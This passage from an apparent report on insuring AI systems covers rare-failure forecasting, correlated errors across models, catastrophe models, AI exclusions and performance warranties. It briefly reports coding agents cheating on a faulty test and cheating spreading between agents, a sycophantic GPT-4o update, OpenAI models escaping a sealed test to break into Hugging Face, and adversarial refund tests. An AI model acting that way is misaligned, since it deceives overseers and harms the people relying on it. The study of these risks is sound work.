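A sample of graded answers can measure small, frequent errors well, but it is much less informative about failures that are too rare to have appeared in any test or that affect hundreds of policyholders in the same week.

Suppose the worst thing the support assistant could do is send one customer another customer's bank details. A tester tries 3,000 queries and sees no leak. If the true chance of a leak is *p* per query, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.1% of queries cause a leak. Over a million queries a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 leaks. At $5,000 each, they would cost $5 million, or 125 times the $40,000 the insurer expects to pay for ordinary mistakes. To lower the limit to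 one leak a year, the tester would need about three million queries without a leak, which is three years of the assistant's traffic.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records only whether a failure happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how likely each query is to cause the failure, even if it hasn't done so yet. They call this the query's elicitation probability. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one the next time. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate that chance from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

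Much of the danger usually comes from a few very risky queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries, because the highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

In an invented example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros falls from six to four, or by a third. Under the straight-line rule, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries.

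| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one causes a leak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test that produced no leaks could therefore still warn the insurer that a year of traffic would probably include some dangerous queries.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

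A forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough to warn an insurer, since it can distinguish a weekly problem from one that happens once in a century. It is not accurate enough to set a premium, because a tenfold error in frequency produces a tenfold error in the expected loss. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, enough to extrapolate from 1,000 queries to the assistant's million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries.

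The probability of one fixed sentence also misses all the other ways of giving away the same information. Counting every harmful answer is more realistic but takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

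estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of answer *xᵢ* under the original and the altered copy, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that is 500 times more likely in the copy counts as 1/500 of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

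Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One harmful request had about one chance in seven million of getting a harmful answer from the model Llama-3.1-8B. A reworded version with the same meaning had about one chance in 700. A test that tries only one phrasing of each request could therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

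They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and a random split put versions of the same request in both groups. Forecasting the answers to new requests would be harder. The method also requires the model's weights, so an insurer couldn't apply it to a product built on a closed model without the provider's help.

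Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is fairly reasonable for a support assistant whose customers ask similar things every month, and Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past traffic. But it is unreasonable for attackers, because they change their queries when the old ones fail. Neither method can predict a faulty future update or estimate how many policyholders it would harm.

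### Why more policies don't remove a shared risk

An insurer usually deals with bad luck by selling more policies. Take *n* policies whose losses each have variance *σ*², and suppose that every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average loss combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies, but *ρσ*² stays the same. The table applies the formula to policies like the support assistant's, whose yearly losses typically differ from the expected amount by 10%.

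| Correlation between policies | 1 policy | 100 policies | 1,000 policies | Unlimited policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, the insurer gains almost nothing after the first hundred policies.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this floor for AI traders. They gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each trade explained by the gap between the stock's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, so about half of the variance was shared. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference, but with only 21 pairs of models,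 the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a disaster, although it involved trading decisions rather than insurance claims. When every AI trader in a simulated market read the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in the baseline. Adding more AI traders made the error worse because they had all received the same bad input.

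### Do AI systems fail together?

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that uses several models may be less diverse than its number of providers suggests.

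In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents running on the same model. By the variance formula, ten such agents reduce random error only as much as 1.4 independent agents would.

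An insurer can build the cost of shared wrong answers into its premium if claims are steady, even when they are high. This would be the case if every assistant misread the same kind of refund question every month. The danger comes from a change that affects many clients at once, such as a bad update or a newly discovered attack. The studies of shared errors suggest that such a change could reach beyond one provider's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

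When a few companies supply most AI systems, a change at one of them is more likely to affect many customers. Trout and colleagues attribute more than 80% of deployments to three model providers and about 60% of the underlying computing services to three cloud companies. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic, for instance by reinforcing users' delusions. A court ruling that widened AI developers' liability could also increase claims from many clients at once, without any change in the technology.

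Trout and colleagues also give three reasons for optimism: providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and engineers usually patch flaws quickly. A backup works well against an outage, when any working model will do, but probably less well against wrong answers, since it may make the same mistakes.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who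 saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters stayed at 12%.

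For an insurer, this weakens the assumption that an agent's runs fail independently. A test of agents working alone would have found a 7% cheating rate and badly underestimated how often a team of them would cheat. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Cheating would become an accumulation risk across policies if it could spread between agents of different companies, but the experiments did not test this.

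### How catastrophe models work

Property insurers face the same difficulty with hurricanes, because one storm can damage thousands of houses. They price it with catastrophe models, which simulate disasters that haven't happened. A hurricane model has four parts:

1. A catalogue of possible storms, each with a yearly probability.
2. The wind speed that each storm would bring to each insured address.
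3. The damage that such a wind would do to a building of that type.
4. The payment due under each policy after deductibles and limits.

The computer simulates thousands of years and adds up the payments in each. The average gives the expected yearly loss. The worst years show how much money the insurer needs in reserve. A 1-in-100-year loss, for example, is the amount that losses reach or exceed in 1% of simulated years.

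Before 1992, most insurers estimated hurricane losses from their own past claims. Few severe hurricanes had hit Florida in the preceding decades, while builders had put up many houses along the coast, so insurers that relied on old claims underestimated the danger. Hurricane Andrew then caused about $15 billion of insured losses in August 1992, and several insurers failed. Simulation models already existed, but insurers adopted them widely only after Andrew.

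In an invented example, an insurer covers AI assistants for 1,000 clients, of which 500 use provider A, 300 use B and 200 use C. Each provider has a 2% chance a year of releasing a defective update, which would cost each of its clients $100,000. The expected annual loss is 2% of $50 million for A, $30 million for B and $20 million for C, or $2 million in total. It would also be $2 million if each client instead had its own independent 2% chance of the same loss.

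The 1-in-100-year loss is about $3 million if clients fail independently, but $50 million if they receive shared updates. Provider A fails about once in 50 years, and when it does, all 500 clients fail at the same time. Even an error predictor that got every client's average failure rate exactly right would not reveal this difference.

The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the insurer adds to its calculation an attack that works on all three providers and costs $100 million. If the attack has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the 1-in-250-year loss is still $50 million. If the chance is 0.5%, that loss rises to $100 million. No current test could tell these two probabilities apart.

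### What an AI catastrophe model would need

CyberCube, which sells risk analytics to insurers and so has a commercial interest in their buying such models, published a framework for AI disasters in 2026. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort possible events into six families:

- legal exposure from a system's design, such as copyright claims over training data;
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on;
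- bad decisions by a system acting on its own;
- physical harm;
- attacks that use AI or exploit it;
- failures in the supply chain, such as a compromised or withdrawn model.

The last family has the most potential to affect every customer at once, and it includes events in which the model makes no errors. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government forced its withdrawal, and it returned on 1 July. A company whose product depended on it could have lost weeks of business, and nobody could have predicted that loss from any measure of the model's accuracy.

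The framework corresponds to the first part of a hurricane model without the probabilities, and it doesn't estimate losses. Laux and colleagues explain one reason the later parts are hard to build. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show what for. Insurers can ask in a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date. Without knowing the current use, an insurer can't estimate whether a defective update would produce a few awkward emails or thousands of wrong payments.

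Trout and colleagues write that insurers would also need to know what share of their clients rely on the same models, clouds, tools and data sources, and how much traffic passes between different companies' agents. Nobody systematically collects these figures. Insurers would also need tests of many agents together, but most current tests cover one at a time. They guess that no more than fifty people in the world study failures among interacting agents full-time. They are encouraged by nuclear insurers, who were rating incidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, probably with help from their own engineers' inspections.

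Error predictors could help with the part of the model that estimates how much damage an event causes. An insurer could test all its clients' systems on the same questions every week and record how closely their error rates move together, especially after a provider's update. After a few dozen updates, it would have a rough measure of the correlation in the variance formula. But that measure would be based on ordinary updates, and a disaster might be unlike any of them.

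The predictor can itself be a common cause of losses. If the insurer prices every policy with one predictor that underestimates refund errors, all 1,000 premiums are too low in the same year.

### Who could carry the largest losses?

For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem. According to Trout and colleagues, they exclude large outages at model providers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In the example above, an exclusion for upstream failures would reduce the insurer's $50 million loss to nothing, and the 500 clients would bear it instead. They could recover little from the provider. As CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes, OpenAI's standard terms cap most of its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think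 tank in Washington.)

A sublimit, which caps the payment for one kind of loss within a larger policy, is a compromise. With a $25,000 sublimit on provider failures, the insurer would pay $12.5 million and the clients would bear the other $37.5 million. But the sublimit caps each policy separately, so the insurer's total exposure still grows with every policy it sells.

Reinsurers, which take on part of other insurers' losses, could cover a limited amount of AI risk by balancing it against other risks. They already do this with hurricanes, which hit thousands of houses together, by balancing Florida storms against earthquakes in Japan. CSIS therefore goes too far when it argues that reinsurance fails if one model serves thousands of companies, because the pool becomes "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones." Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb an AI catastrophe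 in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. Two stronger objections are that reinsurers can't yet estimate the risk, and that a model failure might also trigger claims under the cyber and professional liability policies they already reinsure.

Developers could also insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as the nuclear industry does. Members would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to insist on inspections, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. Developers also need the coverage. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had obtained at most about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But a mutual of three large developers with similar models would pool very little independent risk. If an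 attack worked on all three, they would all have losses at the same time and none could cover the others.

A catastrophe bond raises money for disaster losses in advance. Investors lend the money and earn interest, but they lose some or all of what they lent if a specified disaster happens. The capital comes from outside the insurance industry, so a bad year for insurers doesn't reduce it. Investors in a hurricane bond can use a model's estimate of their chance of losing money. They would have no comparable estimate for an AI bond, so they would probably stay away or demand a very high return.

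Only a government could pay for losses above some size. The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which the US Congress passed after private insurers refused to cover commercial nuclear power at a price that utilities could afford. Reactor operators now buy private insurance, and if an accident exhausts it, all of them contribute to a second layer of coverage. Britain set up Pool Re for terrorism losses in 1993, after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market, and the United States created its own terrorism backstop in 2002.

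CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar layer for AI but introduce it in stages. It would pay only for officially certified catastrophes, and only after the insurance industry had paid a set amount. Trout and colleagues also favour exploring a backstop for the largest losses. Trout's co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers, all of which would benefit if taxpayers bore the worst risks. A government guarantee would also weaken the incentive to prevent disasters, unless the government charged for it according to risk.

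CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear model fits AI badly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, and an accident at one of them is easy to identify. A defective AI model would cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. An official would have to decide whether a month of wrong refunds at 500 companies was one catastrophe or 500 separate mistakes, because the backstop would pay only for a catastrophe. To decide, the official would need each company's records of which model version handled each query and how often the previous version made the same mistake.

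## What do the AI policies and warranties now on sale rest on?

If a customer sues the company that runs the support assistant over a wrong answer, the company's existing professional liability policy may pay, because its wording neither includes nor excludes AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, they found it concentrated in cyber, general liability, directors' and officers' liability, and technology errors and omissions policies, the last of which cover faulty work by technology firms.

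According to Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, insurers such as Hartford and Hiscox set the premium for a standard technology policy from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, even when they add an AI endorsement (an amendment to the policy's usual wording). A company whose AI assistant errs on 10% of queries would therefore pay the same as an otherwise similar company whose assistant errs on 2%, at least until their claims records differ.

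Underwriters may also underestimate the risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

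Silent coverage tends to lead to disputes over wording. Chubb's *Key questions to ask your insurance broker* (2026) warns that AI incidents already lead to claims under several policies at once and to disagreements about what those policies mean. Chubb sells insurance and wrote this for customers approaching renewal, but other insurers share the concern and are rewriting their policies.

### Writing AI out of older policies

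The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes standard wording that many US insurers use. Its optional exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The exclusion's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This includes both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that sends money, although their risks are very different.

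Some insurers want broader exclusions. CSIS quotes a proposed endorsement from W.R. Berkley that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, if a customer alleged that a chatbot had misled her, the insurer could refuse the claim even if an employee had written the message.

More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't always use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

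CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that shows whether eight types of corporate policy cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, nine have limited cover and 90 are excluded. This count overstates the gap, because a company needs only one policy to cover a given risk. For instance, employment practices insurance still covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, so it matters little that a cyber policy doesn't.

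An exclusion makes clear to the insurer and the client who bears the risk, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the AI fails. Once the insurer no longer takes the risk, it stops learning about it. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they lose as a separate policy. Munich Re sells such cover, so it would benefit if they did.

### When the intruder is an agent

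Rooprai and Saini report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal, 2026) that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. Insurers now have to decide whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

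Suppose the support assistant issues $50,000 in refunds that it shouldn't have. The cyber policy may not pay, because nobody broke in and the assistant used access that the company had given it. No customer lost money, so the liability policy has no claim to cover, and the company could bear the whole loss despite holding both policies.

Coverage in such a case can depend on how the policy defines "user". In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS reports that a review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define the term. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. Eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions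 for AI agents.

### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, now under the name aiSure. Its *aiSure* page lists three kinds of cover. A seller of AI can insure the payments it promises to customers in a performance warranty. A company that uses AI can insure its own losses from the system's errors. Both can insure against lawsuits, for example over discrimination or copyright.

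Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells a version of the warranty cover with a limit of up to €15 million. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave examples of the thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*:

- a valuation model that promises to come within 10% of a property's sale price;
- an inspection system that promises to find 95% of defects;
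- a fraud detector that promises to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that payment doesn't depend on legal liability. Insurer and client compare the model's predictions with what happened, using data the business already collects. This works best when the business learns the right answer without extra checking, as it does when a house sells or a cardholder reports a fraud. It wouldn't learn this way whether the support assistant's answers were right, so someone would have to grade a sample before a warranty could pay out.

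Other guarantees use different triggers. Barker, which values luxury goods pledged as security for loans, promises to pay the difference if its valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. In a mortgage example, Munich Re pays when the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That trigger is harder to apply, because someone has to judge how a human would have valued the same house. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a guarantee of 100% accuracy for software that finds faults in solar panels. Software that misses some faults can still carry such a guarantee if the premium covers the expected payments for every miss.

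### What the price of a guarantee has to predict

Jascha Prosiegel of Munich Re told actuaries that the company insures "the risk of errors above expectation" (Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*). If the support assistant answers a million queries a year with a true error rate of 2%, chance alone moves the observed yearly rate by only about 0.014 percentage points. A warranty against rates above 3% would therefore almost never pay because of bad luck, so the insurer mainly needs to know whether the 2% estimate is right and whether the rate will change.

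Suppose the warranty pays $10 for each error above 30,000 a year, and the insurer sees a one-in-20 chance that something pushes the rate to 4%. The expected payment is

0.05 × (40,000 − 30,000) × $10 = $5,000.

The one-in-20 figure matters as much as anything else in the calculation, and a single accuracy test cannot measure it. Prosiegel's slides accordingly list stress tests and variation over time among the things Munich Re reviews. According to Emerj, Munich Re estimates how likely each level of performance is on the chosen measure and uses those probabilities to set the threshold.

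Munich Re describes its assessment in two steps. It first examines how the client built, monitors and updates the model. It then derives what it calls a risk estimator, which uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The company says the premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance, so a prediction of errors helps set the price.

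Two research papers show what such a prediction could look like. In Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, most of the researchers worked for Munich Re or its engineering insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler. They estimate the overall error rate of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier states a confidence for each answer, but that confidence is often too high, so they correct it with graded examples and then average the remaining risk:

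estimated error rate = (1/*m*) Σ (1 − *r*(*xᵢ*)),

where *r*(*xᵢ*) is the corrected probability that the answer to input *xᵢ* is right, and *m* is the number of inputs. Suppose graded examples show that the classifier errs on 1% of its most confident answers and 6% of the rest. If 80% of the client's inputs get a very confident answer, the estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. The client's new inputs don't need grading.

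The researchers compared several corrections on five sets of images, and none was best for every model and dataset. Their own method, which needs no tuning, tended to overestimate, sometimes by too much when there were many categories. An insurer loses customers if its estimate is too high and money if it is too low. One rival method became half as accurate on a set of scenes when the researchers cut the graded examples from 7,500 to 2,500.

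*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate how often a model that predicts a number, such as the health of a battery, will be wrong by more than a stated limit. A warranty on such a model depends on this estimate. Munich Re backs a guarantee of this kind for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries (Carrier Management, 2022). Singh and colleagues prove that one version of their estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true failure rate.

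The proof allows the mix of inputs to change, provided the insurer knows how it has changed. If errors exceed the limit for 1% of new batteries and 5% of old ones, a test set with 80% new batteries would show a failure rate of 1.8%, but a fleet with 80% old batteries would have a rate of 4.2%. The method can correct for this difference by giving the old batteries more weight, but it can't correct for a change in the relationship between the readings and the battery's true health, as might happen with a new battery chemistry.

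Yet Munich Re also covers changes of that sort. Its policy for MKIII, which makes software for lending decisions, includes losses from shifts in borrowers' behaviour. The published methods can't be used to price that risk, so some of the premium presumably rests on underwriters' judgement of how well the client watches for trouble.

The company says it can price model performance risk automatically and in real time, and it points readers to these two papers. Neither paper includes a premium or an insurance claim. Both study models that produce a category or a number, and neither tests a language model that writes refund advice, although aiSure can also cover generative AI.

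### Certificates, tests and lawsuits

Two newer sellers test the AI system themselves. Armilla sells standalone cover of up to $25 million for underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, on behalf of the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. Proeve reports using more than 500 evaluations of AI systems in its underwriting.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies an agent first and then arranges insurance of up to $50 million. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the process. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's safeguards, the client fixes them, and AIUC then tests the live system with thousands of simulated attempts to make it fail. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate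 lasts a year, with new tests every quarter.

AIUC-1 asks for more evidence of performance than its rivals do. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set benchmarks. (Three of the authors work for AIUC.)

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first policy based on the certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the policy can cover an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, but the announcement doesn't include the premium, limit or number of failed tests. AIUC said that audit results directly affect the cost and availability of cover, and that safer systems get better terms (Insurance Journal, 2025).

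These tests measure how often deliberate attempts to cause an error succeed, which is different from the support assistant's 2% error rate. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told VentureBeat that its testers try to get an undeserved refund, or one that is too large. Suppose 1% of such attempts succeed and the assistant handles a million queries a year. If one query in 10,000 is such an attempt, the assistant gives away one refund a year. If one in 100 is, it gives away 100. The insurer needs to know how often people try, which the tests can't measure.

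The certified agent may also differ from the one that causes the loss. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. This matters for ElevenLabs, whose customers have deployed over three million agents with their own instructions and connections. Customers can certify their own agents, and one property website did so in four weeks. Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance.

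Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers clients who are sued over their use of generative AI. It bases its underwriting on records of AI litigation, so it doesn't have to guess how many errors lead to claims, which was the largest uncertainty in the support assistant's premium. But the records are limited, and in Testudo's own data, US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% in the latest year. If that growth continued, an insurer that planned for last year's number of lawsuits would face more than twice as many. Use of AI is growing too, so the risk to each company may be rising more slowly than the number of lawsuits. An insurer also can't use lawsuit records to determine which of two support assistants makes more mistakes.

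| Product | What triggers payment | Who measures performance | What the underwriting uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure warranty | Accuracy below an agreed threshold | Client and insurer, from business outcomes | Past predictions and outcomes, review of the model's development |
| Armilla | Losses from underperformance, hallucinations or regulatory violations | Armilla, before cover starts | Evaluations of AI systems |
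| AIUC | Losses from an agent's failure | AIUC, every quarter | Attack tests, audit |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over generative AI | Nobody | Litigation records |
| Standard technology policy | A claim under general wording | Nobody | Revenue, headcount, industry, past claims |

Most other entrants add AI to policies they already sell. CFC put explicit AI wording into seven product lines in June 2026, and Cowbell added AI factors to its cyber ratings in July. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that just subscribe to someone else's chatbot.

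Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a client governs its AI. Questionnaires are cheap, but the answers can be wrong. According to Proeve, cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they required a second proof of identity at login. Applicants said yes, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began checking for themselves only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

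### Automated driving has claims to count

Insurers have much better evidence about self-driving cars. In 2024, researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles, and the researchers adjusted it for where the Waymo cars drove.

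| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Against drivers of recent cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and two injury claims are a small sample. If such claims arrive at random, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Even a 72% reduction would justify a much lower premium. A robotaxi fleet may also drive at different hours and on different roads from private motorists in the same area, and the adjustment for location wouldn't fully correct for those differences.

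Some insurers already charge less for automated driving. Lemonade, a US insurer, announced in January 2026 that it would cut its per-mile rate by about half while a Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is engaged. That discount needs evidence separate from that for Waymo's driverless taxis, because a Tesla driver has to supervise the software.

Driving is easier to insure because it has a baseline, even though Waymo's cars produced 11 claims in 25 million miles and the support assistant would produce 100 in a million queries. A mile measures exposure to risk in much the same way for a person and a machine, crashes are hard to miss, and courts and insurers have settled what a damaged bumper costs. There is no record of 200 billion answers by human support staff to show how many claims they cause. A general-purpose agent has no natural unit of risk, since one task may be to correct a spelling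 mistake and the next to move a company's payroll.

One operator also owns the whole fleet, runs the same driving system in every car and can log every trip. An insurer of 1,000 support assistants would have to collect records from 1,000 companies that had each set up the product differently.

### Is anyone pricing on an independent predictor?

No insurer is publicly known to set AI premiums using an independently built and tested error predictor. Even for driverless cars, the best public evidence is a count of claims.

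Munich Re comes closest to basing its cover on an error-prediction model. It estimates future underperformance from past results, and it loses money if the estimate is too low, so it has a reason to make the estimate accurate. But Munich Re uses its own estimator, and clients supply much of the data. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that claims experience already supports the product, but gave no figures. Without a comparison of predicted and actual failures, outsiders can't tell whether the estimator predicts failures better than a simple count of the client's past errors.

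AIUC and Armilla base their coverage on test results. Proeve objects that an evaluator who also sells the insurance isn't independent. A separate rating firm could meet that objection, much as credit agencies rate borrowers for lenders. Other insurers rely on questionnaires, company size or litigation records, or refuse to cover AI at all.

Insurers can tolerate a badly misjudged error rate because they limit what each policy pays. An insurer that caps a policy at $25 million still knows the most that the policy will cost. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will want ten to a hundred times as much cover as insurers now offer. With that much cover, misjudging the error rate would cost insurers far more, so they would have more reason to pay for an outside prediction.

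An insurer may already be using an error-prediction model privately. A good pricing model is worth more to its owner if competitors can't copy it, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence that no insurer uses one than it would be in academic research. A client could still ask its insurer whether a lower measured error rate would reduce the premium, by how much, and who would measure it.

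## Could a predicted error rate decide who is liable?

A liability insurer pays only when its client is legally responsible, so it has to predict both how often errors happen and how courts will treat them. A customer who loses $400 because the support assistant gave her a wrong answer might sue on any of three grounds.

| Ground | What the customer has to prove | What an error predictor could add |
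|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused her loss | Evidence of how large the risk was and whether the company could have known about it |
| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the harm, however careful its maker was | Evidence of how often the product fails, and an estimate of what the maker will have to pay |
| Breach of warranty | The product fell short of what the seller promised | A measurement to compare with the promise |

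A warranty claim depends mostly on how the company worded its promise. If it promised that the assistant is right 98% of the time, the measured error rate decides the case. If it promised correct refund advice, the customer only needs to show that the advice she got was wrong.

Under strict liability, a predictor is more useful for setting the premium than for deciding fault. Suppose the company takes every precaution that negligence law requires, and the remaining errors still lead to 40 claims a year of $400 each. It would owe nothing in negligence, but under strict liability it would owe $16,000 a year if those errors count as defects, and the insurer would have to include that in the premium. Care can still matter to whether a product is defective. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and might do so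 by comparing the predicted error rates of two versions.

### How much care is enough?

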